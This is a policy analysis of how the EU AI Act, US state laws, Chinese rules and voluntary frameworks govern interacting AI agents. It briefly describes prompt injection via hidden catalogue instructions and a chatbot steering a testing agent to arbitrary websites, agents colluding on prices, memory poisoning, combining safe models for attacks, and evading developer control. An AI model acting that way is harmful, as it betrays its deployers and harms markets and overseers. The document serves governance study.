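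Trials in realistic settings can supply part of the missing evidence. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents in a live laboratory environment. The paper rightly presents its findings as an early warning rather than a measure of robustness, since a few striking cases can prove that a weakness exists but not how common it is. Tabassi and colleagues also call for controlled pilots, along with continued monitoring after release. Both cost money, and the workshop's participants doubted that grants alone could sustain independent evaluators. Even a well-funded pilot lasts weeks or months, too short to show whether people slowly lose influence over what the agents do.

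## What AI laws require when several systems interact

Testing several companies' agents together is expensive, and few companies will do it unless a law requires it. Most AI laws place duties on whoever makes or uses a particular system, or on whoever trains a very powerful model. The European Union's AI Act goes further than most because a few of its clauses explicitly mention other AI systems. However, those clauses mainly concern a class of high-risk systems that probably doesn't include the agents in the bearings purchase, and they don't apply until December 2027.

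### Who answers for what under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), it regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models by their capabilities. A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks, like the language models that most agents run on. An AI system is the working product, which infers from the data it receives how to produce decisions or other outputs. The Act covers companies that place either on the EU market, even if they are established elsewhere (amended text reproduced in Osborne Clarke, 2026).

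The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, so the rules for both apply. The Commission notes that people sometimes use "agentic AI" for arrangements of several agents, but it sets out no separate rules for such arrangements and calls its views on the subject "only preliminary".

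Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system or model and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses a system. In the bearings purchase, the software company that sells the purchasing agent is its provider and the manufacturer is its deployer. The company that trained the underlying model is the model's provider. With three agents, up to nine companies could have duties connected with one order, each for its own part.

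A company does not become an agent's deployer just by dealing with it. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the Commission's transparency guidelines, explains that a deployer is whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it is used, even without technical control. The manufacturer decides neither whether nor how the supplier's sales agent is used.

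The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out three situations in which a deployer can take on a provider's duties: it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Connecting an agent to a stranger's agent is not one of them. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how companies along the supply chain share responsibility, which could still cover that case.

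### When several agents count as one system

The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices, or is itself such a product and needs a third-party safety assessment. It is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, creditworthiness, education and law enforcement, but not buying parts such as bearings.

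The purchasing agent also would not become a safety component just because the bearings end up in a lift. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrowed that term to systems whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Its recitals exclude systems that serve only automation or efficiency.

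One passage in the draft guidelines could bring some purchasing agents back into the high-risk category. A system's classification depends on the purpose its provider intends, as shown in the instructions, contracts and advertising. If a provider presents its product as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended. An agent sold only for ordering stock would stay outside the category, but a general office assistant might count as high-risk even if this manufacturer used it only to order bearings.

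According to the law firm Freshfields, the guidelines also require a provider to assess several AI systems as a whole when they have a combined purpose or their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. This includes agents that coordinate their actions. Only separable components that do purely procedural or preparatory work may be excluded. For example, a bank could not avoid the high-risk rules by dividing a credit decision among five agents and claiming that each has a minor role.

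Assessing the whole arrangement improves on assessing each agent separately. It could detect the effect of speaking order that Bajaj and colleagues found in loan decisions, which separate assessments would miss.

Lawyers disagree about how far the rule extends. Gowling WLG, another law firm, reads it to mean that companies must assess multi-agent environments from end to end, with responsibility across the full system. Nugteren, a policy fellow at the Quebec AI institute Mila who also works on responsible AI at Microsoft, reads it more narrowly in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*. In her view, the rule covers arrangements of agents that together serve one high-risk purpose, but not risks that arise when separately controlled agents interact outside such an arrangement.

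Nugteren's reading fits the text better. The provider defines a system's intended purpose, and no provider has defined one for the manufacturer's and supplier's agents together. The two agents also have different goals in the sale. The broader reading would make sense if one company had assembled all the agents, for example a marketplace that supplied agents to both buyers and sellers for a high-risk use.

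The guidelines were still a draft in November, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026). Even in final form, they would not bind courts, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Clauses that mention other systems

Suppose the bank also uses an agent to assess the creditworthiness of individuals who apply for loans, and that some applicants have agents of their own to fill in the forms. The bank's agent would be high-risk, and several duties would then bear on its dealings with the applicants' agents:

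- Article 9 requires the provider to identify and analyse reasonably foreseeable risks.
- Article 15 requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors, including those that arise from its interaction with other systems.
- Annex IV requires technical documentation of how the system interacts with other AI systems outside it, where this applies.
- Article 72 requires monitoring after release to include, where relevant, an analysis of interactions with other AI systems.

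These clauses show that lawmakers recognized that AI systems can interact. If applicants' agents learned to phrase applications in ways that misled the bank's agent, the provider of the bank's agent would have to look for the problem and deal with it. Under Article 26, the bank, as deployer, would have to follow the provider's instructions and watch for risks.

But the applicants' agents may not be high-risk, in which case their providers would have no matching duty to study the exchange. If thousands of those agents moved from bank to bank in response to the same small change in lending terms, each bank's provider would see only the applications reaching its own system. Nugteren makes the same objection to Article 72, which does not require providers to share what they find.

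Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with companies that supply AI systems or components used in it, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. This helps when the bank's agent relies on another company's fraud detector. The clause is hard to apply to an applicant's agent, which acts for the other party to the transaction.

None of these duties applies yet. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear.

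Systems already on the market before the relevant date are also exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design later changes significantly, though a separate regime covers systems that public authorities use. But an agent's surroundings can change completely while its design stays the same. A credit agent released in 2027 for human applicants might deal mostly with other agents by 2029, and that change alone would probably not end its exemption.

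### Disclosure to people and not to agents

The transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026 and extend beyond high-risk systems. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission (2026) issued guidelines on these duties in July. According to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, the Commission had agents in mind, among other systems.

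The May draft of those guidelines treated exchanges of actions, as well as messages, as interaction. According to Nugteren, if a provider can't tell whether its agent will meet a person, the agent has to disclose that it is artificial wherever it is likely to meet one. A sales agent built for human buyers would therefore have to identify itself as AI.

The duty protects people, however, so Article 50 doesn't entitle the manufacturer's purchasing agent to learn that the sales agent it contacts is an AI, let alone whose. Even a disclosure would be of limited use. Jones Walker notes that a label doesn't identify who is responsible for the content, and that those who commit fraud are the least likely to apply one.

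The Act's ban on manipulation, which has applied since February 2025, is similarly limited because it covers only certain harmful techniques that distort people's behaviour. An instruction hidden in a supplier's catalogue to trick an AI purchasing agent would probably fall outside the ban unless it also distorted a person's decision, though it might well break other laws.

### What "systemic risk" means in the Act

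The Act defines a "systemic risk" as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant effect on the EU market, and can spread at scale along the chain of companies that build on a model. Financial regulators use the term for failures that spread between banks, but the Act does not use it for the similar case of failures across a whole system of interacting agents.

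A model comes under these rules in one of two ways. The Act presumes that it has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model that falls below this threshold, and it says that the model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. This gives the Commission some room to respond to agents.

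The definition fits some interaction failures poorly. If 100,000 purchasing agents running on a cheap, unremarkable model all switched suppliers at the same moment, the resulting price swing could be large, but it would come from the number of agents and their similarity. The risk would be hard to describe as specific to advanced capabilities, since a simpler model might produce the same swing.

The experts who led the drafting of the safety rules want a narrow scope. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of those rules, they say they assumed the rules would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. They warn that hundreds of models may soon pass the computing threshold, and they ask the Commission to enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. Their concern about overstretching a small regulator is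 reasonable, but narrower rules will cover fewer agent populations.

### What the Code of Practice asks of a developer

Providers of these advanced models can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists "colluding" with other AI systems, and miscoordination or conflict with them, among the model tendencies that may give rise to systemic risk. It also lists interactions with other AI systems as a separate source of such risk. In *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025) of the Cooperative AI Foundation call the Code the first governance framework to acknowledge these risks, but they regard it as only one piece of what is needed.

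A developer need not test for every named source of risk. It first lists possible risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then analyses their nature and sources, and decides which are systemic risks that its model poses. The developer considers collusion at this stage. If it concludes that collusion among its agents could not cause harm on the required scale, it does not have to take that risk any further.

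Regardless of this selection, every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of human control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. None is defined by interaction between agents, although interaction could contribute to any of them.

Once a developer has identified a systemic risk, it must write scenarios of how the harm could occur, evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. It must also set criteria for an acceptable level of risk, with a safety margin, and may release the model only if the risk meets them. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The developer must continue monitoring after release.

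The Code mentions economic security among its examples of risks to consider, so the developer of the model behind the purchasing agent might decide that coordinated price increases across European markets qualify. It could then simulate a market with many copies of its model, perhaps including rival models, since many are available for a fee. It would still lack the private instructions and tools of the supplier's actual agent, and the Code does not oblige the supplier or its developer to provide them.

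Nugteren somewhat overstates what the Code requires. She describes collusion and miscoordination as tendencies "requiring evaluation," but the chapter treats them as potential sources of risk. She also says the Code requires techniques for safe ecosystems of agents, but the chapter lists these techniques, such as model identification and special communication protocols, as examples from which developers may choose. A developer could comply without adopting any of them.

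Her underlying criticism is stronger, because the chapter covers models rather than AI systems, and each signatory assesses its own models. A signatory may write one report for several models if it cannot explain the assessment of one without the others. This lets a developer examine two of its own models together, but it doesn't require two developers to examine theirs jointly. The chapter encourages companies to share evaluation methods and to cooperate with those who build on their models, but leaves the details to them.

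The Code works best when an interaction leads to one of the four mandatory risks. Nugteren cites a 2024 experiment by Jones and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced vulnerable software in 43 percent of cases, against under 3 percent for either model alone. She attributes this solely to their interaction, but the paper's title, *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, points to a person who divides a harmful task between the models. A developer assessing cyberattacks under the Code should consider that scenario, because it must take account of a model's access to other AI models. The four risks include no comparable category for agents that quietly settle on a high price for bearings.

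### Powers to enforce the model rules

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request information from providers of general-purpose models, obtain access to the models and order recalls (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). It can also impose fines. The Omnibus expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for the Act (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

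These powers partly address the problem of divided information. If the three agents in the bearings purchase ran on models from three developers, the AI Office could question all three, whereas no developer could compel the others to answer. However, much of the evidence would be in the records of the manufacturer, the supplier and the bank. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems and also receive reports of serious incidents under Article 73.

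### The bearings purchase under the Act

If all three agents operate in the EU, none is high-risk, and at least one runs on a model with systemic risk, the Act distributes duties as follows in December 2026.

| Party | Role | Main duties now | What it does not have to assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of an agent's model | Provider of a general-purpose model | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data; for the most advanced models, assessment and reduction of systemic risks | Dealings with other developers' models, unless it identifies them as part of a systemic risk |
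| Company that sells an agent | Provider of an AI system | Disclosure to people who deal with the agent; compliance with the bans | How its agent behaves with other agents |
| Manufacturer, supplier and bank | Deployers | Support for staff's understanding of AI; compliance with the bans | The other companies' agents, and their joint effect on prices |
| Operator of the marketplace | None, unless it provides or deploys AI itself | None under this Act | The combined behaviour of all agents on its marketplace |

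Nobody has to run the three agents together before they trade, or to check whether competing suppliers' sales agents collectively keep prices high or whether buyers' agents all react to the same signal. The marketplace operator is best placed to observe these patterns, but the Act may give it no role.

Other EU laws fill some of the gaps. *AI Agents Under EU Law*, a newsletter guide for providers by adamleonsmith, points to rules on digital resilience in finance and on payment services, which would cover the bank's agent. Rules on online platforms may apply to the marketplace. The guide also reports that Spain's data protection authority published 71 pages of guidance on agents in February 2026. An interaction can therefore be regulated even where the AI Act imposes no duty, though each of these laws covers only its own sector or type of harm.

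### Whether foreseeable interactions are already covered

The case for relying on existing law rests on the word "foreseeable". Article 9 does not list the risks that a provider must consider, so it can cover new ones as agents become more common. Companies have adopted shared protocols that let agents built by different developers exchange messages and use common tools. A provider that supports such a protocol could hardly argue that its agent's interactions with other developers' agents were unforeseeable.

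Nugteren accepts much of this, despite her criticism. She thinks providers will find it harder to call interactions unforeseeable as connected agents become standard. She doesn't expect them to test an agent with every possible partner, but suggests they examine how it behaves under competitive pressure, when it receives conflicting instructions, and when it must coordinate with systems with different aims.

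This approach would work well for problems that show up in one agent's dealings. The provider of the bank's credit agent could test whether it misjudges a few simulated applicants, some honest and some deceptive. This requires no new law, and guidance from the Commission would make the expectation clearer.

The general duties work less well for problems of scale, such as a reservoir that eventually runs dry after a seventh agent starts drawing from it. The first six providers could have assessed their agents competently, and none of those agents changed when the seventh arrived. Even if each provider should have foreseen further agents, it would not have known how many there would be or how much water they would use. Only someone who could see the total demand on the reservoir could set a sensible limit. The general duties therefore cover more than some critics suggest, but mainly for high-risk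 systems and for effects that a single provider can observe.

Nugteren also points to a difficulty with agents that learn in use. The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance. An agent that adjusts its bargaining after every deal may never undergo a single identifiable change, even though it behaves quite differently after a year.

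One proposed remedy is to extend the high-risk category. The Future Society, a policy organisation, argues that autonomous action, tool use and coordination among agents may justify updating Annex III. Yousefi and colleagues would go further and classify any highly autonomous system as high-risk, whatever its field. The Commission can add uses to the annex without a new act of Parliament if they meet the Act's criteria.

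A simple autonomy threshold could place an agent that reorders bearings under the same rules as one that decides who gets a loan. Nugteren suggests also considering whether an agent acts on its own initiative and how sensitive its tools are, which would be fairer but harder to apply. Either way, each provider would still assess only its own system, so the problem of the seventh agent would remain.

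Better documentation would be an easier first step. Nugteren proposes that providers describe how their agents behave in competition and cooperation, and disclose when they have not tested them with other agents. The manufacturer could then compare products before buying one, and could ask for logs and identification in its contract. This would not show how a whole market behaves, but buyers would learn when an agent has not been tested with a counterparty, which they may have no way of knowing now.

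### Frontier laws in American states

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, and states have acted first. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have since adopted versions of it, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm thinks Congress is unlikely to override state AI laws broadly, so developers will probably have to comply with several at once.

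California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that addresses catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few specified things, such as helping to create a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

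The definition excludes harm from a model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This implies that a developer remains responsible for assessing combined harm to which its model does materially contribute, even if another company's agent was also involved. The law could therefore apply to more than one developer in a cyberattack by several agents.

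The conditions nevertheless exclude most of the failures in the bearings purchase. A gradual rise in prices is not a single incident, and a misunderstanding about delivery dates is not on the list of specified acts. The manufacturer, supplier and bank would have no duties under SB 53 as users of agents. A large developer can cover all its frontier models in one framework, but the law does not require two developers to assess their models together.

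Two other California proposals concern who might carry out such an assessment. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications, and AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors. An independent body could examine agents from several companies together without any company revealing secrets to a competitor. Neither bill, as introduced, would have required a joint examination, so companies would still have needed a reason to request one.

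### Rules for public AI services in China

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, regulate services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers are responsible for the content their services generate. If a service could sway public opinion, its provider must also complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. The measures do not cover companies that use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

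The Chinese measures divide agents differently from the European or Californian rules. They would cover a shopping assistant offered to Chinese consumers, whatever its computing power, but generally not a manufacturer's internal purchasing agent. If the two dealt with each other, the measures would apply only to the shopping assistant. They don't require anyone to test how services from different providers behave together. They also predate the spread of agents, so they are only a partial guide to how Chinese regulators treat such systems in 2026.

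China's labelling rules, which took effect in September 2025, may be more useful when agents exchange files. They require providers to embed metadata in AI-generated files, including the name or code of the service that produced them. An agent that received a supplier's AI-generated catalogue could in principle read that label and treat the contents with more caution. However, the label would identify the service that generated the catalogue, not the company whose agent sent it.

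## What voluntary standards and company safety policies say about interacting systems

No law requires anyone to run the manufacturer's, supplier's and bank's agents together before they trade, so advice on how to do it has to come from voluntary sources. Government agencies and standards bodies publish guidance for organisations that deploy agents, but most of it covers agents that a single organisation controls. AI developers write safety policies for the models those agents run on, and these policies cover one model at a time.

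Voluntary guidance can still affect companies in practice. The legal publisher Conventus Law notes in *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* that the Singaporean framework is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for their agents. Having followed recognised practice would therefore help a company in a dispute over an agent's mistake. In the United States, the law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects new agent standards to influence what buyers require and how regulators supervise financial institutions.

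### Agents inside one organisation

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives some of the most specific advice on groups of agents. IMDA released it in January and revised it in May after more than 60 companies had commented. The revision added a section on systemic and multi-agent risks, which covers miscoordination, conflict and collusion. IMDA's example of conflict is a customer-support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue-protection agent blocks the refunds.

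For a company's own agents, IMDA recommends the following:

- Messages: agents should communicate through fixed forms instead of free text, which makes it harder for a stray instruction to pass from one to another.
- Memory: the company should limit the memory that agents share.
- Testing: it should test the agents separately and together, looking for competitive behaviour and for what happens to the others when an attacker compromises one.
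- Monitoring: it should log exchanges between agents and decide in advance which events trigger an alert or a halt.
- Changes: it should review significant changes to any agent, because a small change can affect every workflow connected to it.

Fixed forms would not prevent every misunderstanding. The purchasing agent and the sales agent in the earlier example both filled in the deadline field correctly but meant different dates. A form may also lack a field for a relevant concern. In the teams that Shen and colleagues studied, a manager agent often left out the ethical constraint when it split up a job, and a form with fields only for a price and a date would make that omission easier. Companies would need to define each field and add a field for constraints that apply to the whole task.

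IMDA also advises companies to build limits into software where they can, because an agent may ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, does this with its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which records the agent may use and the maximum it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that it doesn't allow. A similar check could stop a purchasing agent from overspending if the company updates the credential whenever it changes the limit.

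In a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, IMDA advises companies to use several agents with narrow roles instead of one that can do everything. This limits the damage any one agent can do. But IMDA also warns that the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially when several unpredictable agents work together. Splitting one purchasing agent into five would reduce each agent's permissions but create new handovers where information could get lost. IMDA says no single arrangement suits every task, and it does not explain how to tell when another agent adds more risk than it removes.

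IMDA does not set a pass mark for the tests. It advises companies to repeat them, vary the inputs and make the test environment as realistic as is safe, but each company decides how much remaining risk it can accept. This is reasonable for a framework that covers both meeting summaries and bank payments, but it means two companies could follow the advice, reach opposite conclusions about the same group of agents, and both claim to comply.

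### Agents that belong to someone else

IMDA acknowledges that outcomes are harder to test and anticipate once agents cross organisational boundaries, especially if a company cannot inspect the other side's system. When dealing with outside parties, it advises companies to set out obligations in contracts, ask for disclosures about what an agent can do and how it handles data, and request features such as activity logs and separate credentials for each agent. If these are missing, the company should consider another product or restrict what the agent does.

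This advice suits a customer dealing with a vendor. IMDA's examples of outside parties are model developers, agent providers, and external tool hosts. The manufacturer could make these requests of the company that sold it the purchasing agent, but it has less leverage over the supplier's sales agent, which a different vendor may have built. A supplier with many customers may refuse to share its logs.

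The organizations in IMDA's case studies mostly manage outside agents by limiting contact with them. The pharmaceutical company MSD uses agents from several software vendors. By default, it confines each vendor's agents to that vendor's own product, because vendors test their agents there and may not have tested actions that cross into other systems. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, did not let its coding assistants connect to external tool servers during the first phase of use.

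Stability Solutions, which builds data infrastructure, runs 26 agents internally and gives them wide access to company information. It was much stricter with Howard, its first agent for outsiders. Howard receives a selected set of data, and employees vet outsiders' messages before they reach it. The company expects to drop this vetting as the agent improves. These precautions are sensible, but they work by reducing interaction. A manufacturer that wants its agent to bargain with dozens of suppliers a day cannot have an employee read every message first.

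An experiment by Google and three Singaporean agencies shows why companies are cautious. One agent tested other organisations' chatbots for safety, and the evaluators considered what would happen if an attacker built a chatbot whose replies contained harmful instructions. In some cases, the agent visited arbitrary web addresses because the chatbot told it to. IMDA gives no failure rate, so the result shows only that the weakness exists. One suggested remedy is to limit the agent to a list of approved websites. This would also protect a purchasing agent, but it would prevent the agent from finding cheaper suppliers not yet on the list.

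Australia's National AI Centre gives brief advice on open environments in *When AI agents interact*. It says companies whose agents connect to anonymous people or agents should assume that the other side might attack or manipulate their agents, or be incompatible with them. It also advises these companies to limit what their agents can reach inside the organisation and to use agreed connection standards. This advice protects the companies that follow it but does little for outsiders whom their agents might harm.

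That limitation matters most for collusion. IMDA recognises that pricing agents at different companies could settle on higher prices without being told to, but none of its recommended controls would reliably prevent this. Restricting messages between agents would not help, because they can collude without exchanging any.

### Security guidance

Cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) also advise companies on using agents. In May 2026, they jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026; CISA, 2026), which divides risks into five groups: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability.

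The Australian Signals Directorate's main advice on AI agents is to introduce them gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks. It also calls for strict control of privileges, continuous monitoring, strong identity management and human oversight. It warns that every added component gives attackers another way in, and that unexpected or compromised behaviour in one component can spread to others.

The law firm Reed Smith says this guidance focuses on systems of several agents working together, while Reid and colleagues cite it as guidance on making a single agent safe. A summary by Digital Watch, *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, reports that the agencies define agentic AI as systems of one or more agents, so the guidance covers both single agents and groups. But its advice is for organisations securing systems that they build or run, so it is most useful under singular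 governance.

Limiting agents to low-risk tasks would prevent many failures, because an agent that cannot make large payments cannot lose much money. However, a company judges risk by what its own agent might do. Reordering a few hundred dollars' worth of bearings is a low-risk task for any one manufacturer, but it could destabilise prices if thousands of manufacturers' agents did it in response to the same signal.

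OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, lists threats in more detail, including in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. IMDA refers companies to OWASP's work for fuller coverage of threats such as memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information for an agent to retrieve later. Companies can use these lists to plan defences, but the lists are less useful when nobody is attacking, as in the reservoir example.

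The Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile, from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, has a wider scope. According to *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026), it covers systems from narrow single agents to highly autonomous groups and calls for governance in proportion to their autonomy. That is a good rule for deciding how closely a company should supervise its own agents, but a weaker guide to collective risk, because many agents with almost no autonomy can still exhaust a shared supply.

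### NIST's unfinished work on multi-agent security

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, a general method for identifying, measuring and managing the risks of AI. NIST says companies can use as many or as few of the suggestions in the accompanying playbook as they like. A manufacturer could use the method to treat other companies' agents as a source of risk, but nothing requires it to.

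NIST has since started work specifically on agents, launching its AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026. According to the American National Standards Institute's announcement, *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the initiative aims to support industry-led standards, encourage open protocols for agents, and advance research on agent security and identity. By April, NIST had asked for comments on securing agents and on a concept paper about identity.

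Common protocols would let agents from different companies work together, and security standards could make their exchanges safer. But a protocol that lets any purchasing agent talk to any sales agent will also lead to more interactions between agents that have not dealt with each other before. How well those interactions go depends on rules of conduct, which a message format does not provide.

NIST's most relevant project for multi-agent systems is a set of security overlays. An overlay adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to a particular kind of system, so that a company doesn't have to work out which controls apply and how. In August 2025, NIST published a concept paper proposing separate overlays for single agents and for multi-agent systems. It planned to release the first public draft of an overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, and then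 the rest one at a time.

Progress has been slow. In January 2026, NIST released an annotated outline for predictive AI, which covers systems such as credit-scoring models. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), still listed the multi-agent overlay as a proposed use case, with no draft, when NIST updated it on 20 October. The project had been renamed because an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

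Even a finished overlay would leave gaps. NIST intends the overlays to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. That aim would cover a leaked customer list, a forged invoice or an overloaded ordering system, but not a price that rises because several sales agents have stopped undercutting one another. Every record could stay private, accurate and available while the price rose.

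### How a capability threshold works

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a frontier safety framework, a policy that links what a model can do to the safeguards it needs. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the common approach as assessing and reducing risks before a model's release. The companies' policies differ in detail, but a capability threshold generally works in four steps:

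1. The developer chooses a serious harm, such as a major cyberattack, and works out how someone could use a model to cause it.
2. It defines a level of capability that would make this harm much more likely. That level is the threshold.
3. It tests the model while trying to bring out its best performance, for example by giving it tools or more time to compute. Researchers call this elicitation.
4. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, such as tighter security for the model's files or training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.

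Checking individual models makes sense because training a frontier model is so expensive that only a few companies do it. A safeguard built into one model can make thousands of products that run on it safer. The approach is much weaker when a dangerous capability comes from combining models.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has two stages and that the threshold is a 20 percent chance of completing both. One company's model succeeds at the first stage 60 percent of the time and at the second 5 percent of the time. Another company's model has these rates reversed. If success at one stage doesn't affect the other, each model alone completes the attack in 0.60 × 0.05 = 3 percent of attempts, which is below the threshold. An attacker who uses each model for its stronger stage succeeds in 0.60 × 0.60 = 36 percent of attempts, and neither developer would discover this by testing only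 its own model, however thoroughly.

Copies of one model are easier to assess. If a model succeeds at a task 10 percent of the time, ten independent attempts have about a 65 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The real figure would probably be lower, because copies tend to fail in the same places and the attacker has to recognise which attempt worked. The developer can measure the result by running ten copies of its own model, but it cannot do the same with another company's unreleased model or private tools.

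Goemans and colleagues judge that frontier safety frameworks can, to some extent, handle dangerous capabilities as models become more agentic, but that interactions between agents may have effects that current frameworks do not account for. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which has such a framework, so this is partly an admission from inside the company. The paper dates from June 2026 and does not cover later revisions. To close the gap, a revision would have to require the developer to test groups of agents, including groups that contain other developers' models.

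Thresholds also exclude most commercial failures, because the frameworks exist to prevent much larger harms. An agent can misread a delivery date or match a competitor's price without any dangerous capability, so a developer could follow its framework exactly and never examine either problem.

### Capability from outside the model

Goemans and colleagues present a broader criticism of checking models before release. They argue that a growing share of what AI systems can do comes from sources other than the model, which they call non-model gains. They describe three main sources:

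- Inference gain: a model performs better when it has more computing power to work on each task.
- Systems gain: software around the model improves its results, for example by giving it tools or dividing work among several agents.
- Asset gain: a user adds something the developer never had, such as classified data or specialised equipment.

Their evidence for inference gain includes DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. For systems gain, they cite Big Sleep, in which Google combined a language model with tools such as a debugger. They describe it as the first language-model agent to discover a previously unknown security flaw. They also cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex hacking system around Anthropic's Claude Code in 2025. In each case, testing the model alone could have underestimated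 what the complete system could do.

One objection is that the underlying model still limits what a system can do. Big Sleep and many other impressive systems used models at or near the frontier, so controlling those models would still control most of the danger. Goemans and colleagues accept that checks on models remain necessary, but reply that cheaper models keep improving, which lets more people achieve dangerous results even if the best results still require a frontier model. This supports adding other checks, but it doesn't show that checks on models have stopped working.

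The argument is weaker for agents with different owners. The examples above all involve one operator improving its own system, which a developer could in principle imitate. Goemans and colleagues discuss the wider effects of many interacting AI systems under "diffusion", one of the limits they think may emerge in the coming years. They warn that a flaw in a dominant model could appear everywhere at once, and that failures could cascade through connected systems such as financial markets. Their case for governing agents separately relies largely on Hammond and colleagues, so it adds little independent evidence that such failures are common.

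They also acknowledge that the remedies would be difficult. Forecasting could help developers predict inference gains, but they consider it much less promising for diffusion, which is hard to measure even now. Rules for whole companies, which they call entity governance, work poorly when responsibility is split among many parties. Their suggestions for agents include better multi-agent tests, limits on what agents can access, and shared protocols and IDs. They think developers may have to work with economists, social scientists and platform companies to understand diffusion.

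Rival developers Anthropic and OpenAI have already worked together on tests of how well their models behave. A test in which their agents bargain with each other would go further. It would still cover only companies that volunteer, and a developer has little commercial reason to pay to find out whether its agents raise prices for someone else's customers.

### Agents as economic and social actors

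Goemans and colleagues want more parties to test and monitor AI systems. Ruan, of the NetX Foundation, argues that large populations of agents need institutions instead. He thinks current frameworks are broadly adequate for systems that a company designs and controls, but fall short when agents find one another through public registries and interact without anyone coordinating them.

Ruan's main example is the population of agents built with OpenClaw. By March 2026, more than 770,000 agents had registered on Moltbook, a social network for agents, although only about 12 percent were active during the period researchers studied. Users could add skills from a public registry with more than 10,700 entries. Ruan reports that attackers circulated 1,184 malicious skills and that a separate breach exposed 1.5 million Moltbook agent credentials. He treats these incidents as signs of missing institutions.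 They show serious security weaknesses, but attackers also plant malicious code in ordinary software registries, so the incidents alone don't prove that agents need a new kind of society.

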